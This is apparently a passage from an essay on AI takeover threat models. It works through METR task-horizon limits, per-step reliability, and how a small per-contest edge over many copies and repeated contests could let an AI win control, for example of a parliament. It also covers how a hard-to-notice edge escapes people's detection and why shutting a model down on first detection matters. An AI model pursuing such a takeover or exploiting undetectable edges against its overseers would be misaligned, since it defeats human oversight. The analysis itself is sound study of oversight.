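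If errors in forecasting a chaotic system double every day, halving the initial error extends the forecast by one day, however long it already is. But if a planner has the same chance of failing at each step, halving that chance doubles the length of plan it can carry out. An AI with a 1% chance of failing at each step has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps, while one with a 0.1% chance of failing has a 90% chance. Steady improvements in reliability can therefore produce the rapid growth METR has measured in the length of tasks AIs can complete.

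METR cautions that its tasks are tidier than most real work and usually have a result that a program can score, and that AIs do worse on messier tasks. The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can run unsupervised for 16 hours. METR also has so few very long tasks that it considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable.

For a takeover, two further differences matter more. METR's tasks have no opponent trying to make the AI fail. And a 50% success rate is useful when someone can check the result and try again, but it is a poor basis for a plan that gets only one attempt. By Ord's formula, a model with a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a person 16 hours would have a 99% chance only on tasks that take a person up to about 14 minutes. The formula may underestimate success on long tasks, because a model that notices its own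 mistakes can fix them before they cause the task to fail.

### When small advantages add up

If the best AI forecasters are only as accurate as the best human ones, people should be able to compete, at least when a decision depends on one good forecast. People could also use their own AI forecasters, as Barak and Edelman expect. But an AI that acts quickly and runs in many copies may get thousands of chances to use an advantage that is too small to notice in any single case.

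Suppose an AI has a 52% chance of winning each of 1,000 independent contests with equal stakes. It would win 520 on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.52 × 0.48), or about 16. A majority takes 501 wins, more than one standard deviation below that average, so the AI has about an 89% chance of winning most of the contests. With 100 contests the chance would be only about 62%, and with 10,000 it would be over 99.99%.

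The value of winning a majority of the contests depends on the stakes. If the contests are for seats in a parliament, 501 wins give the AI control of the government, whereas it can expect to finish only $40 ahead if each contest is a one-dollar bet.

A side with a small edge gains much more if it can use its winnings in later contests. Suppose two sides start with 25 units of money or territory each and stake one unit at a time until one side has nothing. A side with a 52% chance of winning each contest wins everything 88% of the time. But if it starts with 5 units and its opponent with 45, it wins everything only about 34% of the time. That is far better than the 10% chance it would have without an edge, but an AI in this position would still probably lose.

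In prediction markets, winnings can pay for further bets. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on the market Kalshi in seven months, which is almost 16 doublings. But this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and among so many traders the best results will partly reflect luck. Hindustan Times reported that FutureSearch had made 6% on $100,000 since June.

Real contests seldom have equal stakes, so a side can win most of them and still lose overall if it loses the few that matter most. In the spring tournament, the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions but only narrowly won on points, because many of the bots' wins were larger.

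The contests aren't independent either. Copies of one AI share its blind spots, so they may all lose at once. If the 1,000 contests fall into 25 groups of 40, and the AI wins or loses each group as a whole, its chance of winning most of the contests drops from 89% to 58%. Adding more bots didn't reliably help in the tournaments either. Wilson reports that in the summer of 2026, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

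Opponents also learn, so a trick that works on 52% of companies this month may work on far fewer once the first victims have warned the others. This helps people only if they notice that they are losing, and a 2% edge is hard to notice. A side with a 52% chance of losing each contest would still be level or ahead after 100 contests in more than a third of cases.

The outcome differs most from the calculation when one loss ends the series. An AI that people would shut down the first time they caught it would have to win every time. If it had a 52% chance of winning each contest, its chance of winning ten in a row would be about one in 700. So people benefit greatly from being able to detect an attempt and respond decisively. But people have the same problem when they are the ones who must win every time, as when they have to stop repeated attempts to release a deadly virus.
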